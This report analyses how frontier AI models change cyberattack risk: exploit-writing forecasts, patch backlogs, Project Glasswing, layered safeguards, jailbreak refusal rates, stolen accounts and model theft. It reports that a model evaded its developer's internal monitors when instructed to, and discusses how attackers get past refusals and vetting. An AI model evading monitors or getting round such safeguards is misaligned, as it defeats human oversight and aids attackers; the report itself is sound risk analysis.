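In the survey, the median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. (These years come from the report's summary. Its main text gives 2032 and 2030.) Both forecasts predate Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now say the forecasts look conservative.

The change came quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times with the same flaws. Mythos also wrote an exploit for FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, that took complete control of a machine over the network without a login or any action by the victim. The exploit has three of the four features of an elite exploit, but FreeBSD runs on too few machines to meet the 10 million threshold. Mythos's Windows exploits target a very common system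 but work only for an attacker who already has some access to it.

These results come from expert teams at Anthropic with very large computing budgets, so they do not show what a moderately skilled hacker could do in three months. Halstead and Righetti did not think their threshold had been met, partly because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they could not rule out that such a version would meet it. GPT-6 Astra has since gone further against real products, though none of its published exploits clearly has all four features either. The database exploit Irregular described comes closest, but it gives the attacker only the database program's permissions.

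The survey's assumption of an open-weight release may also become realistic soon, because the deputy technology chief of Britain's NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra in 2027.

Defenders might fix the flaws first. If thousands of hackers ask similar models to search the same software, many will find the same flaws, and the vendor can run the same search. Halstead and Righetti expect a more capable model to raise the risk for two weeks to three months after its release, while users are still installing patches, but are unsure about the effect after that. A hacker who needed three months to write an exploit would finish just as this period ended. He would still be dangerous if he had found a flaw the vendor had missed, but less so if everyone was finding the same flaws.

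### Skilled individuals and casual users

The survey's scenario excludes casual misuse almost by definition, because it involves someone already broadly capable in security working full-time on an exploit for three months, which is more than even a typical OC2 operation takes.

Skill would still matter with a good model. The attacker has to notice when the model is wrong, test the worm on realistic machines and release it without being traced. A professional hacker can do some of this himself and fix the parts of the worm that the model gets wrong. A casual user depends on the model for everything, so one uncorrected mistake can end the attempt.

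The number of casual users could make up for some of this. If the same 1 in 10,000 capable actors attacked each year, only 0.25% of the roughly one million OC1 actors, or 2,500, would have to become able to make a destructive worm to produce the 0.25 attacks a year at the bottom of the worked example. RAND's test of Claude Code and the exploit that Anthropic's untrained engineers got from Mythos suggest that agents can already replace some skill, but neither result comes close to a finished worm.

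Casual users could become a major source of catastrophic risk only if a model could turn a short request into a working worm with almost no help, and if they could get that model without safeguards. Skilled individuals could be dangerous sooner, because a model that completes most of the task but makes some mistakes might be enough for them.

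## Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

In the long run, AI probably could help defenders more than attackers, at least for software that somebody maintains. In 2026, though, defenders using AI found flaws much faster than anyone fixed them, and the owners of many machines took weeks to install the fixes or never did.

Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws in software. Someone who finds a flaw in a mail server can report it to the vendor or use it to break in. Even an exploit is useful to a defender, because it proves that a flaw is real and worth fixing first. Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers therefore depends mostly on what happens after a flaw is found.

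### Why the long run may favour defenders

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made the optimistic argument to the publication Transformer in 2025. Attackers and defenders can both find a flaw, but a defender who finds it fixes it. The fix then works against every attacker, while an attacker's discovery is useful only until someone else notices the flaw. Schneier could imagine compilers, the programs that turn code into runnable software, looking for vulnerabilities automatically within ten years, so that developers would fix them before release. He called the period before then "kind of scary".

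Schneier also said that early attempts to have an AI break into a network had gone poorly. That is out of date, since both Astra models have taken over AISI's hardened network. But his long-run argument doesn't depend on that claim, because better models also help defenders find flaws to fix.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe worked on the theory behind this in 2019. They argued that when both sides invest more, the balance can move towards attackers at first and towards defenders later. A simple model shows how. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The number that attackers find and defenders miss is

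N × p × (1 − p)

If a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them, then on average attackers find 9 flaws that defenders miss when that chance is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, 9 when it is 90%, and about 1 when it is 99%. Equal progress on both sides therefore hurts defenders until each side finds half the flaws, and helps them after that.

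Nobody knows where real software is on this curve. Anthropic's count of possible flaws in open-source code rose from about 23,000 in May 2026 to about 38,000 in November, so its search was still far from finding them all. But it was also scanning more projects and using more models, which would raise the count anyway. The curve also assumes a fixed program, whereas developers keep adding code. Halstead and Righetti think the long-term effect depends partly on how much new software appears and how many of its flaws developers catch before release.

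Attackers and defenders may also find many of the same flaws, which would leave attackers with fewer that defenders don't know about. This overlap helps defenders only if they act on the flaws they find. Halstead and Righetti cite Garfinkel and Dafoe for the view that automation will increase the overlap, but add that people using different models, prompts and tools may find different flaws.

### From a known flaw to an installed patch

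Halstead and Righetti list seven things that affect the balance for worms. Most apply to other attacks as well.

| Factor | Side that AI favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Unclear | Both sides can use the same models |
| Overlap between the two sides' discoveries | Unclear | More overlap helps defenders, but its size is unknown |
| Writing exploits | Attackers | They can attack sooner |
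| Writing patches | Defenders | They can offer a fix sooner |
| Installing patches | Attackers, for up to three months | AI does less to speed up this step |
| Fixing flaws before release | Defenders, in the longer term | Newly checked software starts to replace old software after perhaps 6 to 12 months |
| Reactions to major attacks | Defenders, in the longer term | Companies improve their security afterwards |

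Installation is the weak point because the vendor can't do all of it. Suppose half of all systems install a patch within 30 days, at a constant rate. Then

share still unpatched after t days = 0.5^(t ÷ 30)

An exploit ready 30 days after a patch is released can hit the 50% of systems still unpatched, while one ready after a day can hit about 98%. To bring that 98% down to 50%, owners would have to patch half of all systems in one day instead of 30. Attackers can plausibly speed up that much, since Google has already found a system that turns new patches into attacks without human help.

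Users appear to patch software faster than they used to. A study covering 2008 to 2014, which Halstead and Righetti cite, found that it took between 15 and 268 days for half of users to patch, depending on the software, and between 129 and 799 days for 90% to do so. Patching was faster in 2021 for Microsoft Exchange, an email system with flaws that attackers were already exploiting when Microsoft released a patch. Owners had patched 80% of servers after 10 days and more than 92% after 23. Halstead and Righetti found no comprehensive recent data, but they think it plausible that users of widely used software now install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months.

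The constant rate in the example is also too optimistic, because some systems never get the patch. If n is the share that never does, and half of the rest install it every h days,

share still unpatched after t days = n + (1 − n) × 0.5^(t ÷ h)

If 20% of systems are never patched (n = 20%) and half of the rest are patched within 30 days (h = 30 days), 60% of all systems are still vulnerable on day 30. The 20% stay vulnerable however quickly the others are patched.

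Some owners have good reasons to delay patching. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) notes that, according to the US Director of National Intelligence, patching kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage of the NSA's internal network in November. Thapa and colleagues write that infrastructure operators run older systems continuously and have few opportunities to test changes. A power company may therefore take longer than a web shop to patch a flaw, even though it may have more to lose from leaving the flaw open.

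### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest public attempt to give defenders a head start. Anthropic (2026) launched it in April with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners, who use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software before attackers have a comparable model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's case is close to what Schneier had in mind, because Mozilla controls the code and can fix the flaws it finds.

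Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this code itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the May totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
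| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about 3.

In May, Anthropic said the patch count was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so many patches were still to come, and partly because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Timing can't explain most of the November backlog, though. By around early September, Anthropic's public ledger already listed about 2,300 flaws that it had reported and not withdrawn. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed only 27% of them two months later.

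The main shortage seems to be people to check and patch flaws. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from elsewhere, asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic can't check its own findings fast enough either. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings by November, and Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that review.

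The raw totals probably exaggerate the danger. The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but these include flaws that maintainers may never fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later counted only 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his count.

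If half of the flaws labeled serious are not, maintainers have less to fix, but someone still has to work out which half. Anthropic keeps the details of the backlog secret at first, so an attacker has to find the same flaw independently.

AI can write patches as well as find flaws, but the only figures on AI patching come from Anthropic. Customers of its Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code, without relying on volunteers or a formal reporting process. The flaws may also have been easier to fix, and Anthropic did not say how many of the patches worked or broke something else. Still, the gap between this rate and the 3 a day for open-source software suggests that review and coordination slow open-source repairs more than writing the code does.

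### More flaws and more zero-days

The US National Vulnerability Database published more than 17,000 security flaws a month in October and November 2026, up from about 4,000 a month in 2025, according to IPinfo. Defenders and researchers presumably found most of them, which is good in the long run, but for now system owners have about four times as many published flaws to deal with.

Attackers are finding more vulnerabilities too. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026). Until then the numbers had been fairly stable. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year over the previous four years.

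Chance is a poor explanation for the jump. If zero-days appeared independently at a steady 8 a month, a month with 22 would happen about once in 30,000 months. But zero-days can come in clusters, since one group may use several in the same campaign, and August is only one month. Google can also count only the exploits that somebody catches, so better detection would raise the figure, and nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 22 involved AI. With those caveats, the increase fits the first half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where both sides find more vulnerabilities and the number known only to attackers grows.

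### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Defenders' biggest test so far came from PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. On 21 October its developers released patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains the basic mistake. When PHP runs out of memory, it jumps to its clean-up routine, even if it has only half built some data. The clean-up code treats that data as complete, so an attacker who has carefully arranged the leftover data can make PHP run their own instructions.

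PHP's maintainers had known about the flaw for two years, according to their post-mortem. They were not concerned at first, and they changed their minds several times about how to fix it without breaking third-party extensions. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), researchers at the security company Wiz say that proving the flaw exploitable took a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could do, and that frontier models made this substantially easier. Many old flaws may have been safe in practice only because exploiting them was too much work.

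Defenders found two critical PHP flaws early. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) reports that a researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol found one of them and Wiz independently found both. OpenAI, Wiz and others then spent two months helping the maintainers prepare. The internet company Cloudflare had rules ready to block known attacks on its customers' sites, so those sites had some protection even before their owners installed the patch.

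iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) reports that a researcher posted what appeared to be full details of the flaws before the agreed disclosure date. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempted attack even earlier, on 17 October, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Amazon doesn't know how that attacker obtained the exploit.

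Installation then went very well in some places and badly in others. IPinfo followed 87,865 websites that did not yet show a fixed version on 22 October.

| Who installs updates | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The owner of each cloud server | 12.5% | 22.7% |

If the cloud owners had kept up their pace from the first two days, they would have reached about 61% after two weeks. Instead, most of those who patched did so quickly, and the rest did nothing. Both groups had the same patch available, so the difference came from whether a professional was responsible for installing it, and the quality of anyone's AI can hardly explain it.

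The scanning company Censys counted 32.5 million vulnerable PHP services after nearly a week. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the number at 29.6 million on 30 October. Most of these services can't simply update. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that about 24 million of the roughly 43 million services that reveal their version run PHP 8.1 or older, for which there is no official release with the fix. The developers published code that owners of some older versions could build into PHP themselves, but owners who haven't updated in four years are unlikely to do that. Censys relies on the version a server reports, and Linux suppliers often fix a flaw without changing the version number, so the counts of vulnerable versions are probably too high. But they also leave out the roughly 60 million services that hide their version.

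Tens of millions of systems stayed open to a publicly known flaw that attackers could exploit without a password or any action by a victim. Similar conditions allowed the worms of 2017 to spread. But @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reports that two weeks later nobody had confirmed a mass compromise. The security firm Kaspersky explained that the attack depends on how each server builds PHP, uses memory and runs its applications, which makes a universal exploit hard to write. Investigators found about 19,000 devices, of which attackers had selected only 240 as targets.

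PHP2Shell also gives an attacker only PHP's own permissions, which is the second way it falls short of an elite exploit. These two shortcomings probably did more than patching to prevent a worm, given how many systems remained vulnerable. A flaw that affected as many machines and worked identically on all of them would have been a much harder test for defenders.

Hundreds of supposed PHP exploits appeared online after the patch, many of them apparently written by AI, and they did not work. Defenders had to check them all, which took time they needed for patching. Attackers looking for a working exploit had to sort through them too, and a casual user would have found that much harder than a professional.

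### Which attackers would faster patching stop?

Halstead and Righetti point out that the offense-defense balance depends on which attackers and defenders are involved, so it can favor one side in ransomware attacks on hospitals and the other in Chinese espionage against the US government.

Faster patching hurts attackers who depend on n-days, which includes many criminals and nearly all casual users. The gang in this report's opening example got into the manufacturer through a flaw whose patch was two months old. If a hosting company had installed that patch within two days, the gang would have needed another way in or another victim. In the autumn of 2026 it would have easily found another victim, because more than three-quarters of the owner-run cloud sites in IPinfo's sample still showed no fix after two weeks. If large companies patched within hours and small ones never did, weaker attackers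 would shift towards smaller targets. This would hurt small companies but make a single catastrophic attack less likely, except for a worm attack, which can exploit unpatched machines in bulk.

States have more ways around a patch. The clearest confirmed use of PHP2Shell was against 25 firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Entrevue links the attackers to China. @IT reports that they combined the PHP flaw with a second one in Linux to take full control, then stole service passwords, user lists and private keys. Patching the firewall the next day closes the original hole but doesn't cancel the stolen passwords. A new patch may be irrelevant to an intruder like Volt Typhoon, which spent months inside an American power utility.

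Large-scale searches for flaws could still hurt states by exposing the ones their stockpiled exploits rely on. The NSA used EternalBlue secretly for at least five years. To use invented numbers, suppose widespread AI searching raises the yearly chance that someone else finds and fixes such a flaw from 5% to 40%. The chance that it stays secret for five years would fall from 77% to 8%, and a state would have to replace its exploits much more often. The same models would also make replacements cheaper, so a state with plenty of skilled staff might be no worse off, while a weaker one that had bought or stolen a few good exploits could lose most of their value.

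Defenders need to notice unusual behaviour to stop someone who logs in with a real password, and AI may help with that too. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and block a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account. This is a single case reported by the model's developer, and the thief had to move money to succeed. There seems to be no published measurement of how well AI detects an intruder who has a valid login and is only maintaining access for now.

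## Do safeguards and restricted access stop the actors who matter most?

Safeguards probably stop many casual users and slow skilled individuals who rely on a commercial model. They do much less against states and the best criminal groups, which can wait for a comparable open-weight model or steal a frontier model. Rich states can also train their own. Restricting access to a model is still useful, mainly because it gives defenders some months to fix flaws before more attackers have the same abilities.

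### Which attackers company policies describe

Many large AI developers publish safety policies in which they promise to add safeguards or limit who can use a model once it reaches certain capability thresholds. A company worried about amateurs will test for different things than one worried about intelligence services.

Some thresholds describe what a model can do. OpenAI's High level, one step below Critical, covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, whoever the attacker is. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. Google DeepMind's cyber level covers a model that helps with high-impact attacks that would add harm on a severe scale. Amazon's February 2025 policy instead describes a person, a "moderately skilled actor".

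The table gives the wording that Zhang found in six policies and our judgement of the closest RAND level.

| Company | How the policy describes cyberattackers | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a moderately skilled actor" | OC1 or the lower end of OC2 |
| Microsoft | From "low-skilled" to "a well-resourced and expert actor" | OC1 to at least OC3 |
| OpenAI | "professional hackers" and "unilateral actors" | OC2, possibly higher |
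| Meta | No attacker, but work that would take "human expert teams one month or more" | OC3 |
| Google DeepMind | "well-resourced state actors" | OC4 or OC5 |
| Anthropic | No description | None |

Zhang collected these phrases from anywhere in each policy, so some may come from passages about security or testing rather than the threshold itself. The labels are also vague enough that two companies could get the same test result and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Halstead and Righetti use "moderately skilled" for OC2 hackers, while Amazon's example of a moderately skilled actor has only an undergraduate's understanding of hacking.

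It is also hard to predict what a company will do after its model crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may behave better than its policy suggests. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

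### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, yet the company's main safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), has no cyber threshold. The policy covers four risks: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research.

Anthropic's published reasons are general. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026 prioritises risks that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and in which AI plays a clear part. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that. The policy also reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

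Anthropic does not apply its listed criteria to cyberattacks, but cyber risk could plausibly fall short of them, since even NotPetya did not destabilise a global system. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, acknowledges the argument that cyber risk is not catastrophic enough on its own, but finds its omission "odd" and thinks a company must deal with it in practice. We think the argument from past attacks is weaker than it was in February, because Mythos's exploits and the automated attacks Google found in November are specific reasons to expect a change.

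Anthropic does not seem to have changed its position. Its change log (Anthropic, 2026) lists no cyber threshold up to May. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect after that, in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists new thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons among the changes since February, but nothing on cyber.

Anthropic does address the risk in other ways. A separate compliance document covers California's definition of catastrophe, which includes cyberattacks. Anthropic also limited Mythos to about 40 organisations at first, according to Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026), although Halstead and Righetti put the number at roughly 150. It later gave the public Fable, a version of Mythos with strong cyber safeguards. But none of the policy's four thresholds required these steps, so outsiders have no written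 rule for predicting what Anthropic will do with its next model.

### How the layers work

Developers combine several safeguards because each one misses some misuse.

- **Refusals.** The developer trains the model to turn down harmful requests.
- **Classifiers.** Separate AI systems read the requests and answers and can block an answer while the model is writing it.
- **Monitoring.** Slower checks look for misuse afterwards. A cheap model can screen everything and pass suspicious conversations to a better one.
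- **Account checks.** The developer looks at who is asking and restricts or bans accounts that seem dangerous.
- **Tiered access.** Vetted users get a version with fewer limits.

Anthropic described most of these layers in 2024, mainly as protection against chemical and biological misuse. OpenAI now uses similar layers against hacking. It applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk and checks more of their history for misuse.

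Monitoring is harder when a business customer does not allow the developer to store its data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic introduced a system for such customers that automatically checks for misuse without retaining their data.

Several layers work well together only if an attacker who gets past one is still likely to fail at the next. Suppose a casual user has a 20% chance of getting past each of three layers. The chance of getting past all three is

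0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

A team with an 80% chance of getting past each of three layers would get past all of them 51% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why adding layers does more to stop weak attackers.

Most users get OpenAI's Astra with its normal limits. A small group of testers was the first to receive a less restricted version with advanced cyber capabilities, and OpenAI planned to extend those capabilities to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published exploit-writing results for Astra come from the less restricted version, so an ordinary customer can't simply buy the performance that led OpenAI to call the model Critical.

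Tiered access makes vetting more important, and strong attackers are probably better than weak ones at getting through it. Help Net Security reports that North Korea's fake IT workers already use language models to write CVs and sound authentic in interviews with Western companies. A state that can get its people hired under false names might also get them approved as security researchers with access to a restricted model, though there is no public evidence that any state has done so.

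OpenAI also monitors Astra for harmful actions that no user requested. But OpenAI found that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when instructed to.

### What a refusal rate of 91.5% means

OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its limits. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share Astra did not refuse, 8.5%, was about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41%.

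This doesn't mean that OpenAI stops 91.5% of attackers, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse the same request every time and a series of refusals may draw attention to the account. An attack may also need dozens of useful answers, which would make it harder than this calculation suggests.

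The figure measures refusals by the model itself. OpenAI did not say how useful the other 8.5% of answers were, or how many of them its other safeguards would have blocked. The tests were also OpenAI's own, and a good score on them is weak evidence that Astra would hold up against a state team that spends months looking for new jailbreaks. The figure also does not show how often Astra refuses legitimate requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

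Anthropic has begun preparing its safeguards for stronger attackers, but so far not for people seeking help with cyberattacks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, meant to match the hundreds of people in its reward programme. Anthropic completed that goal in October 2026 after comparing the system's results with human findings on its biological weapons classifiers. It hopes the work will help it stay ahead of state-sponsored teams.

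### What GovAI's respondents expected

Halstead and Righetti asked their experts and superforecasters how two policies would change the risk of a worm that causes more than $10 billion in damage. They compared each policy with the survey's default scenario, in which an open-weight model without safeguards lets many OC2 hackers write elite exploits.

Under the first policy, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits, and protects its parameters well enough to stop most individual hackers from stealing them. Under the second, the developer gives Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and three vetted groups of bug hunters an unrestricted version for four months, then publishes its parameters for everyone.

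The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each policy would reduce the risk. Respondents disagreed widely about the size of the effect, and some expected it to be small. They generally thought that safeguards would mostly affect OC1 and OC2 actors and that more sophisticated attackers could get past the safeguards. They also thought a developer would struggle to tell an attacker from a legitimate researcher, even if it could see both users' requests.

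If safeguards mainly stop individuals, their value depends on who would otherwise release a worm. We can estimate this with figures from the earlier discussion of individual hackers, for the case in which AI does all the work on the worm. In the last column below, we make the extreme assumption that safeguards stop every individual but no group or state.

| Source of estimates | Chance of a worm in a year without safeguards | Chance if safeguards stop only individuals |
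|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti | 30% | 11% |
| Median expert | 91% | 89% |
| Median superforecaster | 94% | 92% |

The experts' and superforecasters' totals are implausibly high, and far above what the same groups said when asked directly about a $10 billion worm, so comparing the columns is more useful. Stopping individuals removes almost two-thirds of the risk on Halstead and Righetti's estimates, but hardly any on the other two sets, because those respondents expect criminal groups or states to release a worm anyway. Real safeguards would probably also slow some criminal groups, so safeguards would be more valuable than the table suggests.

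Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders, who have a lot of software to protect and many flaws to fix. Since the survey, open-source maintainers have fallen further behind during Project Glasswing, which supports that doubt. Some respondents also argued that publishing the model after four months would cancel much of the benefit, since attackers could keep using it indefinitely. Anthropic can avoid that by keeping Mythos private, but it can't stop other developers from publishing similar models.

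### Open-weight models

If the gap of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in mid-2026 held, open-weight models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and Astra between January and April 2027. Data Protection Report cited a wider estimate of 6 to 24 months for Mythos-like abilities to reach the broader market. AISI's estimate is probably better evidence because it comes from tests of models.

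Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer monitor users, update the safety filters or withdraw access. Zhang points out that users can also train away the model's refusals. Leading open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about, even though they have the least control over their models after release.

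The FBI's ARTEX findings show that attackers already use open models such as DeepSeek's. Safeguards on American models therefore mostly delay access to the best tools for casual users and ordinary criminals. States can use the same open models but depend on them less.

### Stolen accounts

Some criminals break into companies' cloud systems to use their AI accounts. According to Help Net Security, Google's Mandiant unit dealt with several such cases in 2026. Some victims' bills rose by more than $100,000 in a day, and the worst losses reached $1 million. Underground shops resell the access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

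At those prices, the 73 million tokens in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range would cost between $7 and about $1,800. The lowest price is probably for a much weaker model, but an OC1 hobbyist could still afford some of this access.

A stolen account helps a buyer avoid identity checks and bans because it belongs to someone else, but the model's refusals and the developer's classifiers may still apply. The access may also be brief. In one case, the owner's login details worked for about 24 hours before someone revoked them, although a botnet had made millions of requests by then. The shops also advertise jailbroken models, but there is no public test of how well these work.

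A stolen account with vetted access would be much more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, because the developer has already relaxed its safeguards for that user. Each organisation that joins a defenders' programme therefore adds another network from which an attacker might steal such an account.

### Theft of the model itself

Someone who steals a model's parameters can run the model outside the developer's control, without the classifiers, monitoring or account checks. Running a large model still requires expensive computers, but a state or a rich criminal group could pay for them.

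According to Anthropic's February report, its security programme is meant to protect its models from theft by most non-state attackers, including criminal gangs and industrial spies. The programme does not cover states that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that defending against these attackers would require more investment in security than it had made so far. For Astra, OpenAI added encryption of the saved model and stricter isolation of its internal systems, but it has not said which attackers these measures would stop.

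Google DeepMind's policy gives a reason to worry less about the theft of models that could help build biological weapons. The people who would gain the most from such a model have few resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal it. That argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, because a team that can break into a leading AI company already has the skills to use a hacking model well.

Model theft could also help weaker attackers. Many of Halstead and Righetti's respondents worried that a sophisticated group would steal a model, remove its safeguards and sell elite exploits as a service. Buyers would then not need access to the model. This would make risks from strong and weak actors harder to separate, since an OC2 hacker's worm might depend on a model that an OC4 team stole.

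### What restrictions cost defenders

Security researchers ask many of the same questions as attackers, so safeguards block some useful work. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model for help with exploits, and 100 of them are malicious. If the safeguards block 92 of the malicious users and 5% of the legitimate ones, they block 4,995 legitimate users, who make up about 98% of everyone blocked. These numbers are invented, but any developer whose security customers are mostly honest faces the same problem.

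OpenAI said before Astra's launch that its safeguards would hinder users more than it ultimately wanted. They may pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running work that does not appear directly related to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's developer interface stops. OpenAI has not published how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work or how many security fixes they delay.

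Restricted access also favours defenders who are already strong. Data Protection Report expects the benefits of Mythos to go mainly to these organisations, and doubts how much will reach those that need help most. CNA's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* quotes Anthony Grieco, Cisco's security chief, as saying that Mythos has fewer limits than earlier models and helps experienced staff reduce false alarms. He also said that organisations need enough computing power and a carefully built working environment to get the most from it. A small software company might lack both, even if Anthropic gave it access.

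However, many defenders could not use more discoveries. One experienced researcher with early access to Mythos told CNA that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with for months if not years". A team still fixing known flaws loses little by waiting a few months for a better model. Defenders who need help writing and checking patches lose more, so blanket refusals of security work could do more harm than limits on writing exploits.

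## Which evaluations best track the catastrophic risk?

The most useful tests measure whether a model can overcome an obstacle that has held dangerous attackers back. For a mass worm, the main obstacle is writing a reliable exploit for widely used software, and public tests come fairly close to measuring that. An attack on infrastructure requires staying hidden in defended networks for a long time, which public tests measure poorly.

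Developers mostly test what a model can do because the alternatives are worse. The Frontier Model Forum compares several kinds of threshold. A threshold on training compute is the easiest to check, but more compute doesn't always mean more risk. The most direct threshold would be on the risk itself, such as the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack, which is hard to estimate reliably. Capability thresholds are a compromise, and they work only if the tests measure abilities that matter.

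### Tests of a single skill

Capture-the-flag tasks are cheap to run, and a computer can score them. They used to give good early warning that a model could help novices, since a model that fails easy tasks is unlikely to be much use to anyone. They no longer distinguish well between the best models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites a rise in solve rates from 6% to more than 75% within twenty months, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of the Cybench tasks on a single attempt.

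A high score on these tasks is weak evidence that a model could carry out a real attack. Most of the tasks involve one machine or a few, and the instructions state the goal. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a company may have hundreds or thousands of connected machines, so an attacker must first work out which ones are worth attacking. Security quizzes are even weaker evidence. In one set of results that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite, models scored about 70% on knowledge questions but only 20 to 40% on multi-step attacks.

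Tests of vulnerability discovery measure how well a model finds flaws in real code. A useful result includes the number of flaws found, the number missed, and the false alarms. The security company XBOW had ten experts test Claude Mythos Preview this way, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. This ability helps skilled attackers more than casual users, because skilled attackers can judge which flaws are worth exploiting. It also helps defenders, so more discoveries do not by themselves show that the risk has risen.

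Tests of exploit development on real software are the best available indicator of the risk from worms. Irregular's FrontierCyber, for example, uses real software, so a model can't succeed by spotting a weakness that the test's designer planted. But a single success rate for all exploits leaves out the details that matter most for a worm. A test aimed at worms would record, for each exploit, which of the four features of an elite exploit it has.

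The evaluation would also record how often the exploit works on ordinary machines with different settings. For the PHP flaws of October 2026, an exploit had to suit each server, so a model that broke into one test server would have passed many exploit tests without being able to create a PHP worm.

### Tests of a whole attack

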